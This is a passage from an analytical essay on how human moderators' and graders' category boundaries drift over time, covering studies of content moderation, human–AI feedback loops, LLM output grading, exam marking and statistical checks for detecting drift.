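Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* by applying the same eight norms to Reddit comments from two periods. They trained classifiers to pick out likely violations, and crowd workers then checked a sample.

| | 2016–17 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
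| Comments that violated the norms (95% confidence interval) | 6.25% (5.36–7.13) | 4.28% (2.50–6.26) |
| Share of violations that moderators removed | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 10 |

Violations may have become less common, but the two intervals overlap. Moderators also removed a larger share of the comments that violated these norms. They might have become stricter, but better filtering tools or more moderators could have had the same effect. To tell whether moderators had widened the category, one would also need to know whether they were removing a larger share of the comments that did not violate the norms. The study did not track changes in individual communities' rules.

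### Labelling old posts again after a rule change

Pinterest has a procedure close to the missing test of human reviewers. Its specialists maintain a "golden set" of labelled items. When a policy changes, they relabel the set under the new rules, and Tian and colleagues compare the old and new labels to see which items the change affects. The company then tests its reviewers and language models against the new labels only.

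The comparison measures the effect of the new policy accurately only if the specialists' own judgment has stayed the same since they first labelled the set. If they have become stricter, that shift will look like an effect of the new policy. To check for this, the specialists could also relabel some of the items under the old policy, in random order and without seeing their earlier answers. If 8% of items moved from acceptable to violating under the new policy, but 2% did so under the old one, the rule change would account for about 6 of the 8 percentage points. Pinterest has not reported such a control or published how its human reviewers' scores changed over time.

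The golden set can also reveal an error that a whole team shares. Tian and colleagues measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and also compare their verdicts with the golden set. If a team's members all shifted their boundaries in the same way, they would still agree with one another but less often with the golden set. The company treats high agreement with low correctness as a sign that labellers have misunderstood the policy in the same way. Scores repeated over time would show whether they had misunderstood it from the start or had drifted.

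Such checks depend on someone suspecting the labels. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) identified 18 recurring problems from interviews with people who build these systems. Their explanations for why a model's quality may decline after release include rapidly changing data, hostile inputs and differences in data distribution, but not reviewers gradually changing how they apply a rule. OpenAI's moderation team deliberately revised its instructions after discussing ambiguous cases, but its account gives no measure of drift between revisions.

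### Pressures to remove more and to remove less

Laws and advertisers can pressure platforms to enforce their rules more widely. Germany's Network Enforcement Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act expose platforms to large fines, and in July 2020 more than 1,200 businesses and civil society groups joined an advertising boycott of Facebook over hate speech. Mchangama and colleagues argue that such pressures lead companies to remove content when in doubt, but they did not test this. Even if companies do respond this way, they may do so by changing their rules or software rather than through reviewers' judgment.

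Pressure to avoid wrongful removals works in the opposite direction. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, Meta said that violent content had increased on Facebook because of changes it made to reduce mistakes. It then took steps to limit the increase, including improving its enforcement guidance. This is good evidence that a platform's priorities affect what stays up, though again the changes were deliberate.

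Appeals reveal only wrongful removals, and their number differs greatly between categories, as Meta's figures for Facebook in the last quarter of 2021 show.

| Category | Posts acted on | Appeals | Posts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 8.2 million | 799,400 | 363,900 |
| Hate speech | 17.4 million | 769,800 | 293,000 |
| Violent and graphic content | 25.2 million | 3,800 | 6,100 |

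Users filed nearly one appeal for every ten actions Meta took against bullying, but almost none for its actions against violent content, perhaps because Meta often covers violent posts with a warning instead of removing them. If reviewers learn the results, appeals should narrow their idea of bullying more than their idea of graphic violence. But software took many of these actions, and restoring a post may correct the software without any reviewer hearing of it. Restorations also don't show how many appeals succeeded, because Meta restored more violent posts than users had appealed.

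Quality checks can be one-sided as well. When prevalence rises unexpectedly, Pinterest has specialists re-examine the violations that contributed most to the rise. It also designs its prompts to minimise false positives while still catching enough violations. Both practices make sense when false positives cause most of the error, but they could gradually narrow the category. Pinterest partly guards against this by sending a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers, who can also find missed violations.

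The evidence on quotas and habituation is weaker. Quotas may make reviewers' categories shift more by leaving less time for each post, since in the laboratory, categories shifted less in people and tasks with slower responses. Reviewers who see severe abuse all day may also come to regard ordinary insults as mild, which would narrow their category. The contrast effect in Wilson's model predicts this narrowing over a series of items, but it provides little evidence about months of exposure. No one appears to have measured how quotas or habituation affect working moderators' category boundaries.

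## Judging AI output: biased classifiers and criteria that change during grading

Reviewers in a flagging system usually know something about the classifier's verdict, because items often reach them only if the classifier flags them. If the classifier has learned a slightly too wide category from earlier reviewers, its flags might lead later reviewers to widen the category further. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this kind of loop with pictures of faces.

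### How a network enlarged a small bias

In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the session, when they answered "more sad" 57% of the time, compared with 52% afterward.

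The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were again sadder. It classified 65% as more sad. To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the same kind of network on three other sets of labels. The table gives bias as the percentage points by which "more sad" classifications exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias in labels | Bias in network |
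|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The same small bias had very different effects depending on how noisy the labels were. The network could not predict random labels from the pictures, so it always chose the more common one. People's answers were partly random, and the network trained on them was less biased than with random labels but more biased than with less noisy ones.

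A network that always picks the most likely label also amplifies a shared bias, as a majority vote does, but this probably explains only part of the growth. Suppose the sadness of the sets and people's errors both follow normal distributions. If people are right 63% of the time and answer "more sad" 53% of the time, a network that perfectly predicted their most likely answer would choose "more sad" for about 58% of sets. The real network chose it for 65%, perhaps because it could not detect some differences between sets and chose the more common label in those cases.

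Lower noise in the DiagnosUs labels may also explain why the networks trained on them did not amplify the labellers' bias. Each of those labels combined nine people's answers, while each label for the faces came from one person.

### How far people followed the network

In the last stage, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone. They then judged 300 more, and for each of these they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time.

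The participants' first answers shifted too, even though they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that set. Working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. When they worked with the network, the figure rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. By then they had taken on about three-quarters of the network's bias.

Another group saw other people's answers instead of the network's. Two more groups saw one kind of answer but believed it was the other.

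| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

In the last group, the average was 51.5%, against 50.6% when its members had worked alone. The human partners had answered "more sad" about 55% of the time and the network 65%, so this difference in bias prevents a clean comparison of people with AI. In the groups given false descriptions of the source, people shifted less when they thought the network's answers came from a person, and they shifted towards human answers when they thought these came from AI. Both the size of the bias and people's belief about its source therefore seem to matter.

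Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the shift persisted, and they call for research on how long it lasts. The face experiment ended while people were still working with the network. Another of their experiments shows that a shift can last at least briefly after exposure ends. People chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after they viewed pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Once the pictures were off the screen, people chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32% before viewing them. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no significant change.

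People may not notice such an influence. In a third experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was heading right and worked with several algorithms in turn. One algorithm overestimated the share by 25 percentage points on average, and people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were about equally large. A good classifier might therefore correct reviewers whose standards had slipped, through the same process that lets a biased one mislead them.

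These experiments resemble a flagging system more than the Harvard dot studies do, because they include a classifier trained on people's labels. But the researchers did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so they tested only one pass from people to the network and back to people. Participants saw the network's verdict on every set, whether sad or happy. Reviewers mostly see items that the classifier has flagged and rarely learn which ones it passed over, so they may find it harder to tell where it draws the line.

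### Graders who rewrite their own criteria

People can also change a category because judging examples helps them decide what they want from it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in people grading a language model's output and named it criteria drift. Their nine participants, who included software engineers, machine-learning scientists and startup executives, all had experience building on language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's answers. In the standard task, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other named things from each of 100 tweets, and participants marked some of its answers good or bad.

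Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had a rule that the items the model picked out should be proper nouns. At first they marked an answer bad if even one item broke the rule. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

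If the target category is "bad answers", the new criteria expanded it horizontally, in Haslam's sense, while the looser rule about proper nouns narrowed it. Shankar and colleagues did not count how many grades would have changed in each direction, so the rate and overall direction of drift cannot be determined from their study.

One participant twice marked an answer bad without believing it was, only to be consistent with earlier grades. This complicates any test of reviewers, because someone who remembers an old verdict may repeat it after changing their mind. Their boundary can then look steady on repeated items even though they would judge similar new items differently.

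### Drift or reasonable learning?

These participants knew they were changing their rules, whereas boundary drift happens without a decision to change them. Some of the changes look like ordinary learning. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." For example, all the participants had a rule against hashtags, and the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". One participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted only the hash symbol removed. The original rule didn't cover this case, so there was no earlier standard to drift from.

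The change to the proper-noun rule is more ambiguous. The two participants may have realised that the strict version was unnecessary, or they may have lowered their expectations because the model kept breaking it. Showing them answers from a better model would help distinguish the two. If they then went back to the strict rule, it would mean that their standard depends on what they have recently seen, as range-frequency theory predicts.

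Shankar and colleagues doubted that criteria would settle if people graded for an hour or two longer, because participants had adapted their criteria to the particular answers they saw, and new answers would keep arriving. They compared graders to judges in court, whose standards develop from case to case, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes.

A teacher who revises a marking scheme can re-mark the earlier scripts so that every student faces the same standard. Several EvalGen users likewise wanted to change their earlier grades. If a reviewer in a flagging system changes her standard and nobody revises her old verdicts, the training data will contain two standards, however sensible the new one is.

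A later study supports the idea that people's criteria depend on the examples they see. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had experts and ordinary users write criteria for answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the question alone and then after reading a model's answer. Five language models did the same. The criteria changed in the second stage and converged on features of the answers. The researchers warn that language models which write criteria this way may reinforce mistakes in the answers. But the study compared lists of criteria and did not test whether people would judge the same answer differently.

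Graders can also become less careful without changing their criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on fluent writing and let more errors pass. The researchers deliberately changed the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so the results can't separate a change in the evaluators from the effects of the new tasks and scoring.

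### The same research idea rated weeks apart

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, came closer to isolating a change in people's standards. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on each of two occasions, usually about three weeks apart. Each time, six ideas came from an AI system and one came from a published paper in the researcher's field. The idea from the paper was the same both times, and the researchers did not know it would return.

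The average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so people became more lenient, if they changed at all. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. Different ways of handling outliers gave rises between 0.31 and 0.48, and only some of these were statistically significant.

The paper's title is thus stronger than its main result. Individual ratings moved, but mostly in ways that look like random inconsistency. One person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points for the researchers to be confident that the person's opinion had changed. In a separate group of 24 people who rated the same seven ideas both times, ratings rose by only 0.13 points (−0.24 to 0.51). The researchers take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey did not cause the rise in the main group. It is also weak evidence against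 a general trend towards leniency.

The shift, though uncertain, affected whether the AI system appeared to improve. The system had generated 100 ideas for each participant, and an automated evaluator had chosen the six for the first occasion. The researchers then adjusted the evaluator to match participants' first ratings and had it choose six again from the same 100. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the unchanged idea had gained 0.44 points over the same period. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, the AI ideas' gain became a loss of 0.16.

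On average, nearly three of the six ideas appeared in both selections. When the researchers left those out, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it.

The improvement may still be real, because the confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. The correction adds a lot of noise because it relies on only one unchanged idea per person. If the true rise in leniency were 0.44 points, a study of this design would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

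The comparison still shows how an operator could misread a rising confirmation rate. If reviewers confirm a larger share of a retrained classifier's flags, the classifier may have improved, or the reviewers may have become readier to confirm flags. The operator can tell which only by having reviewers judge some items from the earlier round again.

### An illustrative model of repeated retraining

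No one appears to have measured how far a boundary moves with each round of retraining in a live system. A simple model can still show which quantities would matter, though its numbers are invented.

Let b be the boundary on a severity scale from 0 to 1. In each round, reviewers start from the classifier's current boundary and lower it by s. Engineers then retrain the classifier on the new verdicts, but give a share a of the weight to the original standard, b₀, perhaps by keeping some of the first labelled items in the training data. The next boundary is

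b′ = (1 − a)(b − s) + a·b₀

If a is 0, the boundary falls by s in every round and the drift never stops, at least until it reaches the end of the scale. If a is greater than 0, the pull towards b₀ gets stronger as the boundary moves away, until it cancels the next step down. Setting b′ equal to b gives the point where this happens:

b = b₀ − s(1 − a)/a

With s = 0.02 and a = 0.2, the boundary settles 0.08 below its starting point. The table shows the drop for different values of a at the same s.

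| Weight on original standard (a) | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A small weight on the original standard has little effect in the first few rounds and still allows a large shift in the end. The weight can also shrink unnoticed. If engineers keep 10,000 original labels while the training set grows from 20,000 items to 200,000, those labels fall from half of the data to a twentieth. In Adam and colleagues' hospital simulation, false positives rose more slowly when engineers kept the original training data, which is consistent with the model.

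The assumption that reviewers lower the boundary by the same amount, s, in every round is probably wrong. The boundary barely moved for the Harvard students who saw a constant mix of items, so s might fall to zero if a review queue settled into a stable mix. If s starts at 0.02 and halves every round, the total drift is only 0.04, even with no weight on the original standard.

Retraining could also keep s from shrinking. A classifier with a lower boundary sends reviewers more mild items, so clear violations make up a smaller share of the queue, which could lead reviewers to widen the category again. Feedback from appeals could instead reduce s, or even make it negative.

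The step may also depend on how much reviewers disagree. In the face experiment, the same three-point bias in the labels became a bias of 3, 15 or 50 points in the network as the labels got noisier. A boundary that reached cases reviewers often disagree about could therefore start to move faster, even if the reviewers' own bias stayed the same.

The model also assumes that reviewers adopt the classifier's whole shift before adding their own. By the end of the session, people in the face experiment had taken on about three-quarters of the network's bias. If reviewers adopted three-quarters of the classifier's shift each time and then lowered the boundary by another 0.02, the drift would level off at 0.08 even with a = 0. The drift therefore continues indefinitely only if reviewers fully replace their old boundary with the classifier's each time.

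**Averaging old and new labels.** The weighted-average formula is a fair approximation of where a classifier trained on old and new labels places its boundary if reviewers are inconsistent near the boundary and the shift is small. But if every reviewer had a sharp boundary, items between the old and new boundaries would have conflicting labels, and with a = 0.2, four-fifths of those labels would follow the new standard. A classifier that picks the most likely label would then adopt the new boundary completely, and the old labels would have no effect until they made up half of the total.

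Finally, b₀ counts as the right standard in this model. If reviewers have learned to recognise abuse they used to miss, weight on the original labels limits that improvement as much as it would limit an error. After a deliberate rule change, engineers would need to relabel the original items so that they no longer pull the classifier towards the old rule.

### Human review of flagged conversations

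AI developers run systems that flag possible misuse of their own models. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools look for harmful prompts, answers and uploads, while software and a trained team review reports from users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that reviewers also assess flagged activity in context, because automated systems may miss a user's intent. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for more detailed human review or find a violation serious enough for a ban, which the user can appeal.

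TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's statement that a small team trained on its policies reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may inform the police. "Imminent" and "serious" are matters of degree, like "marked" distress in psychiatry.

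OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no earlier figure, but regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. A rise in later reports would not by itself show that reviewers had changed what they regard as imminent.

The journalist Joseph Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes people reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, which is a different task from deciding whether flagged use breaks a rule. Still, people who grade a model's answers may change their criteria, as the EvalGen users did.

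Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives enforcement totals for the first half of 2026, and the January edition of the same page covers the previous six months. The last two rows of the table follow from those totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
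| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The company may have begun to ban people for more doubtful reasons while keeping the same standard on appeal. A new detection method that made more mistakes, or more lenient decisions on appeal, could also have raised the success rate. The bans cover several kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and a change in the mix could alter the rate too. Some appeals from one period may have been decided in the next.

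The figures do not show how many bans involved human review. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the classifiers that detect violations are versions of Claude, the company's AI model, either prompted or specially trained for the task. It mentions people who review Claude's answers during training but does not describe how people review flagged use.

Neither this overview nor the two sets of enforcement figures reports whether reviewers apply the rules consistently over time. The label audits and calibration sessions in OpenAI's 2022 paper compared people with one another at about the same time. Companies may test their reviewers' consistency without publishing the results. The missing figure is the share of old cases that reviewers now decide differently under the same policy, with separate counts for changes towards and away from a violation.

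## Exam marking and the methods for detecting drift

Exam programmes regularly check whether their markers have become harsher or more lenient. When a test reuses a question from an earlier year, the new markers also score some of that year's answers, and the programme compares the new scores with the original ones. This is called trend scoring. The old answers have not changed, so if their scores rise overall, the markers are probably more lenient than before.

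The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US schoolchildren. Current markers receive a pool of answers that others scored in an earlier assessment. A second marker also rescores 5% or 25% of the current answers, depending on sample size, which shows how well markers agree within the same year.

NCES's *t statistics*, published by the US National Center for Education Statistics, gives NAEP's test for drift:

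t = mean change in score / standard error of that mean

If 100 old answers score 0.1 points higher on average when re-marked, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.06 and t is about 1.7. Marking of a question stops if t is above 1.5 or below −1.5. With large samples, about 15% of checks raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. When marking stops, the trainer and the scoring supervisor usually discuss answers with the markers or retrain them before it resumes. NCES gives no figures for how much this changes the scores.

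### What long-run studies of markers have found

Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, followed 104 markers of a Finnish speaking test for second-language learners across 45 marking sessions and 59,899 candidates between 2009 and 2019. As a group, the markers became somewhat more lenient. The lead examiner, and whether markers trained and worked on site or remotely, could also affect scoring.

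The researchers used a statistical model that separates a marker's severity from a candidate's ability. This kind of model can compare two sessions only if something links them, such as markers who took part in both. If all those markers had become more lenient together, the higher scores would appear in the model as higher candidate ability.

Answers with fixed scores avoid this problem. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes an exam-marking company's research on three rounds of a school test in several US states, from 2016 to 2018. The researchers compared the scores markers gave to benchmark answers with the scores experts had given the same answers. Maths marking was fairly stable, and marking of short English answers became slightly stricter. For English essays, markers became slightly stricter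 on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The net effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

This small effect is reassuring for exams, but drift may matter more when reviewers decide whether to remove a post. A student's total combines many judgments, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out, whereas a removal decision may depend on a single judgment.

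Standards can also shift within one exam. In the clinical exams studied in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners scored live performances and some identical video recordings. They scored the recordings 1.3 points (6.2%) lower late in the sequence than early. The other scores showed no significant linear trend, so the shift was visible only in the scores for the identical recordings.

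Some raters become more generous with practice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes an experiment in which 168 people rated ten short stories, one a day, in random order. They tended to rate each story higher than the one before. They said rating had become easier and more enjoyable, but did not believe they had become more generous. Asking reviewers whether their standards have changed may therefore reveal little.

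Staff turnover can also affect the stability of marking. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency varied from year to year. The group's marking was steadier when its members stayed than when many newcomers joined. A past measurement of a moderation team may therefore be a poor guide to its current standard if many members have since left.

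There is little evidence on whether retraining restores an old standard. Retraining its labellers changed Meta's published figures, but did not necessarily return the labellers to their original standard. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* retested practitioners who rate how well children are functioning. Their total scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.990 when they first qualified, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. They still ranked cases in almost the same order as the reference, but a correlation cannot detect a uniform shift, and would have been the same if every practitioner had added ten points to every score.

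### Why agreement between reviewers is not enough

Agreement between reviewers has the same weakness. Suppose two reviewers each say yes to 30 of 100 comments in January and give the same answer on 90 of them. In June they each say yes to 45 of the same comments and agree on 90. The number of yes verdicts has risen by half, but Cohen's kappa has risen slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80.

Comparing reviewers with one another also can't show whose standard has changed. If two members of a four-person team become more lenient, the gap between them and the other two looks the same as if the other two had become stricter. Items with fixed labels show which pair is further from the old standard.

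Falling agreement is a useful warning, but its cause is often unclear. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means a pair of annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

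Annotators' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clearest for two of the three annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as labelling on autopilot.

Run length also depends on how common each label is, however. If labels came in random order, the average run would be

1 / (1 − Σp²)

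where p is the share of each label and Σ means adding up over all labels. In the final dataset about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so chance alone would produce runs of about 1.6. If positive tweets dropped to 5% and the other two labels were equally common, the figure would be 1.8. A change in the tweets, or in where annotators drew the line, could therefore lengthen runs without any loss of attention. The third annotator judged the same tweets and showed a weaker trend, so the tweets are probably not the whole explanation. Shuffling each person's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would show how many of them were due to chance.

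Timing predicted agreement better than speed or tweet length did. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets labelled more than a day apart. This would fit standards that shift from day to day, but the long gaps occurred mostly in later batches, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes, including the students' workload. Annotators who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking, although they could not see one another's labels.

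### Four checks for a flagging system

To detect boundary drift, an operator has to rule out the other reasons reviewers might say yes more often. Four checks rule out most of them.

| Check | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Hidden anchor items in the review queue | The incoming items have changed |
| Random sample of unflagged items | The classifier is selecting different items |
| Blind relabelling by fresh reviewers | Memory of old verdicts, or a quirk of whoever does the check |
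| Dated log of rule changes | The operator changed the rule |

Reviewers should not be able to tell anchor items from ordinary work. Old dates, dead links or an outdated layout could give them away, so software should remove or update these. Because the anchor items stay the same, a new kind of abuse on the platform cannot directly change their labels. It could still shift where reviewers draw the line by changing what else they read, and the check is meant to detect that kind of effect.

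A retrained classifier may send reviewers a higher proportion of clear violations, which would raise the share of yes verdicts even if the reviewers' standard stayed the same. To account for this, reviewers can also judge random samples of both flagged and unflagged items. Weighting each sample's results by the size of its group estimates the share of all items to which reviewers would say yes, and that share does not depend on which items the classifier flagged.

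The sample of unflagged items has to be large. In the earlier review queue example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain only about one missed target. Operators can include extra items that scored just below the flagging threshold, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the total.

Fresh reviewers, who have not worked on the queue, can judge a mixture of items from January and June without seeing the dates or the original verdicts. Suppose the original reviewers said yes to 20% of the January items and 26% of the June items, while the fresh reviewers say yes to 20% and 21%. Then the June items were slightly worse, but most of the increase came from a change in how the original reviewers judged. If the fresh reviewers are unusually strict, this affects both months.

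This works only if the fresh reviewers have not learned the current team's habits, so they should train on the written policy and on examples labelled before the period being checked. NAEP similarly uses answers from previous years to train and qualify new markers.

After each assessment, NAEP updates its records of scoring decisions and adds notes on how markers handled new types of answer. A flagging system's log should also include small clarifications, since a series of them can move a boundary. If anchor labels change abruptly on the date of an entry, the new rule is the likely cause. A slow change between entries is more likely to be drift.

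### Choosing the anchor items

Anchor items are most informative near the concept boundary. If reviewers lower their criterion by half a standard deviation, the share who say yes to a borderline item rises from 50% to 69%. For a nearly harmless item, the share rises only from 2% to 6%, and for a blatant violation from 98% to 99.5%. To detect this shift with repeated items, an operator would need about three and a half times as many nearly harmless items as borderline ones, and eight or nine times as many blatant ones. A few clear cases are still useful for spotting carelessness.

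The operator's choice of anchor items can also make a reviewer appear to drift, as may have happened in the re-reading of moles and melanomas at Massachusetts General Hospital. If the reviewer originally labeled most of the anchors "no", random inconsistency alone will change more labels to "yes" than to "no".

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) examines the same bias in trend scoring. Exam programmes often choose which old answers to rescore by their first score, for example by taking an equal number from each score level. That choice can determine whether the usual tests show leniency, severity or no change. Donoghue and Sgammato therefore use answers that two people scored in the first year. Among answers with the same first score, they compare the second marker's scores from that year with the new markers' scores.

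In a flagging system, a second reviewer in January might have said yes to 20% of the items the first reviewer had rejected. If reviewers in June say yes to 30% of such items, random inconsistency accounts for 20 percentage points, and the other 10 may be drift. Donoghue and Sgammato simulated this method with 50 to 1,000 rescored answers and found that it had good power to detect drift and a false-alarm rate somewhat below the nominal one. An operator building a new anchor set can avoid mistaking random inconsistency for drift by choosing the items first and then collecting a new baseline verdict for each.

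### Testing for a change in one direction

McNemar's test compares the number of changes in each direction. Suppose that 400 anchor items have a baseline verdict from January and a new one from June. The verdict is the same for 358 of them, changes from no to yes for 30, and changes from yes to no for 12. If reviewers were only inconsistent, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and one would expect about 21 of each. McNemar's statistic is

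(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7

If there were no drift, a value at least this large would occur about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006). The net change is 18 items, or 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 7.6. This figure applies to the anchor set and would overstate the change in the whole queue if most anchors were borderline and most of the queue was not.

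The calculation treats the 42 changes as independent. If one reviewer made 20 of the changes to yes, the result may be weak evidence about the rest of the team, so the operator should also look at each reviewer separately.

**Sample size.** For an 80% chance of detecting drift at the usual 5% level, the number of repeated items needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

Here d is the share of items whose label changes in either direction, and δ is the net change. In the example, d is 0.105 and δ is 0.045, so n is about 400. If the net change were half as large and d stayed the same, the test would need about 1,600 items.

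*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* had far fewer hidden repeats, with 40 per annotator in each of two batches. One annotator made seven changes into or out of "annoying", split almost evenly between the two directions. Even a six-to-one split would have had a p-value of 0.125, so only seven changes in the same direction would have been statistically significant.

All the repeats also came back within the same batch, so they could not measure a shift between batches, but there are some signs of one. The annotator with the balanced changes found four uses of "rather than" in 2019 papers annoying, all in the second batch. In a later set, this annotator marked 17.9% of uses from 2026 papers as annoying, up from 11.5% in the first two batches combined. The researchers say this fits growing sensitivity, which the annotator also reported. The second annotator's rate fell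 from 8.3% to 5.0% in the later set. Repeating items from the first batch in later ones would have tested the growing-sensitivity explanation directly.

As a precaution against prevalence-induced concept change, the researchers kept some 2019 papers in the second batch.

**Repeated testing.** An operator who tests for drift every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. Dividing the threshold by 12 would largely prevent this, but the result above would then no longer be significant, because its p-value of 0.006 is slightly above the new threshold of 0.004.

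Adding up the changes over several months detects slow drift better than testing each month separately. Suppose reviewers judge 100 new anchor items each month, and 7 change to yes and 4 to no. A single month's statistic is only 0.8. After twelve months there are 84 changes to yes and 48 to no, giving a statistic of 9.8 and a p-value of about 0.002. The operator should decide in advance when to test the running total, because testing it every month raises the chance of a false alarm. Each month's verdicts should also always be compared with the original baseline. If they are compared only with the previous month's, a category can widen considerably without any one step looking large.

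A false alarm matters less if it leads only to a discussion, which may be why NAEP can accept so many. An operator that retrains its classifier after every alarm would need a stricter threshold.

Reviewers who recognise an anchor may repeat their old verdict instead of judging it afresh, as one of the graders using EvalGen did. Long gaps between repeats help. Giving each anchor to a different reviewer the second time also helps, but differences between the two reviewers then add noise.

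Another method avoids repeating items. The operator sets aside a large pool of January items before anyone has judged them and sends reviewers a random sample of the pool each month. Because the samples all come from the same pool, a steady rise in yes verdicts should come from the reviewers. However, this method needs more items. If about half of the items get a yes, detecting a rise of 4.5 percentage points takes about 1,900 items in each of the two periods compared, instead of about 400 repeated ones.

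Anchors can become outdated because the meaning of a comment can change even when its wording doesn't. If a harmless phrase becomes a coded insult, a reviewer who rejects it in June may be applying the January standard correctly. Operators therefore need to replace some anchors occasionally. If the current team labels the replacements, any drift in its standard becomes part of the new reference. A panel that labels old and new anchors together can guard against this, because its verdicts on the old ones show whether it still applies the original standard.

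### Sending cases to whoever is more reliable

Some researchers have tried to work around changes in human judgment as they happen. In learning to defer, software either decides a case itself or passes it to an expert. Most versions assume that the expert's reliability is constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let the decision to defer depend on time and on whether the expert's recent answers were right.

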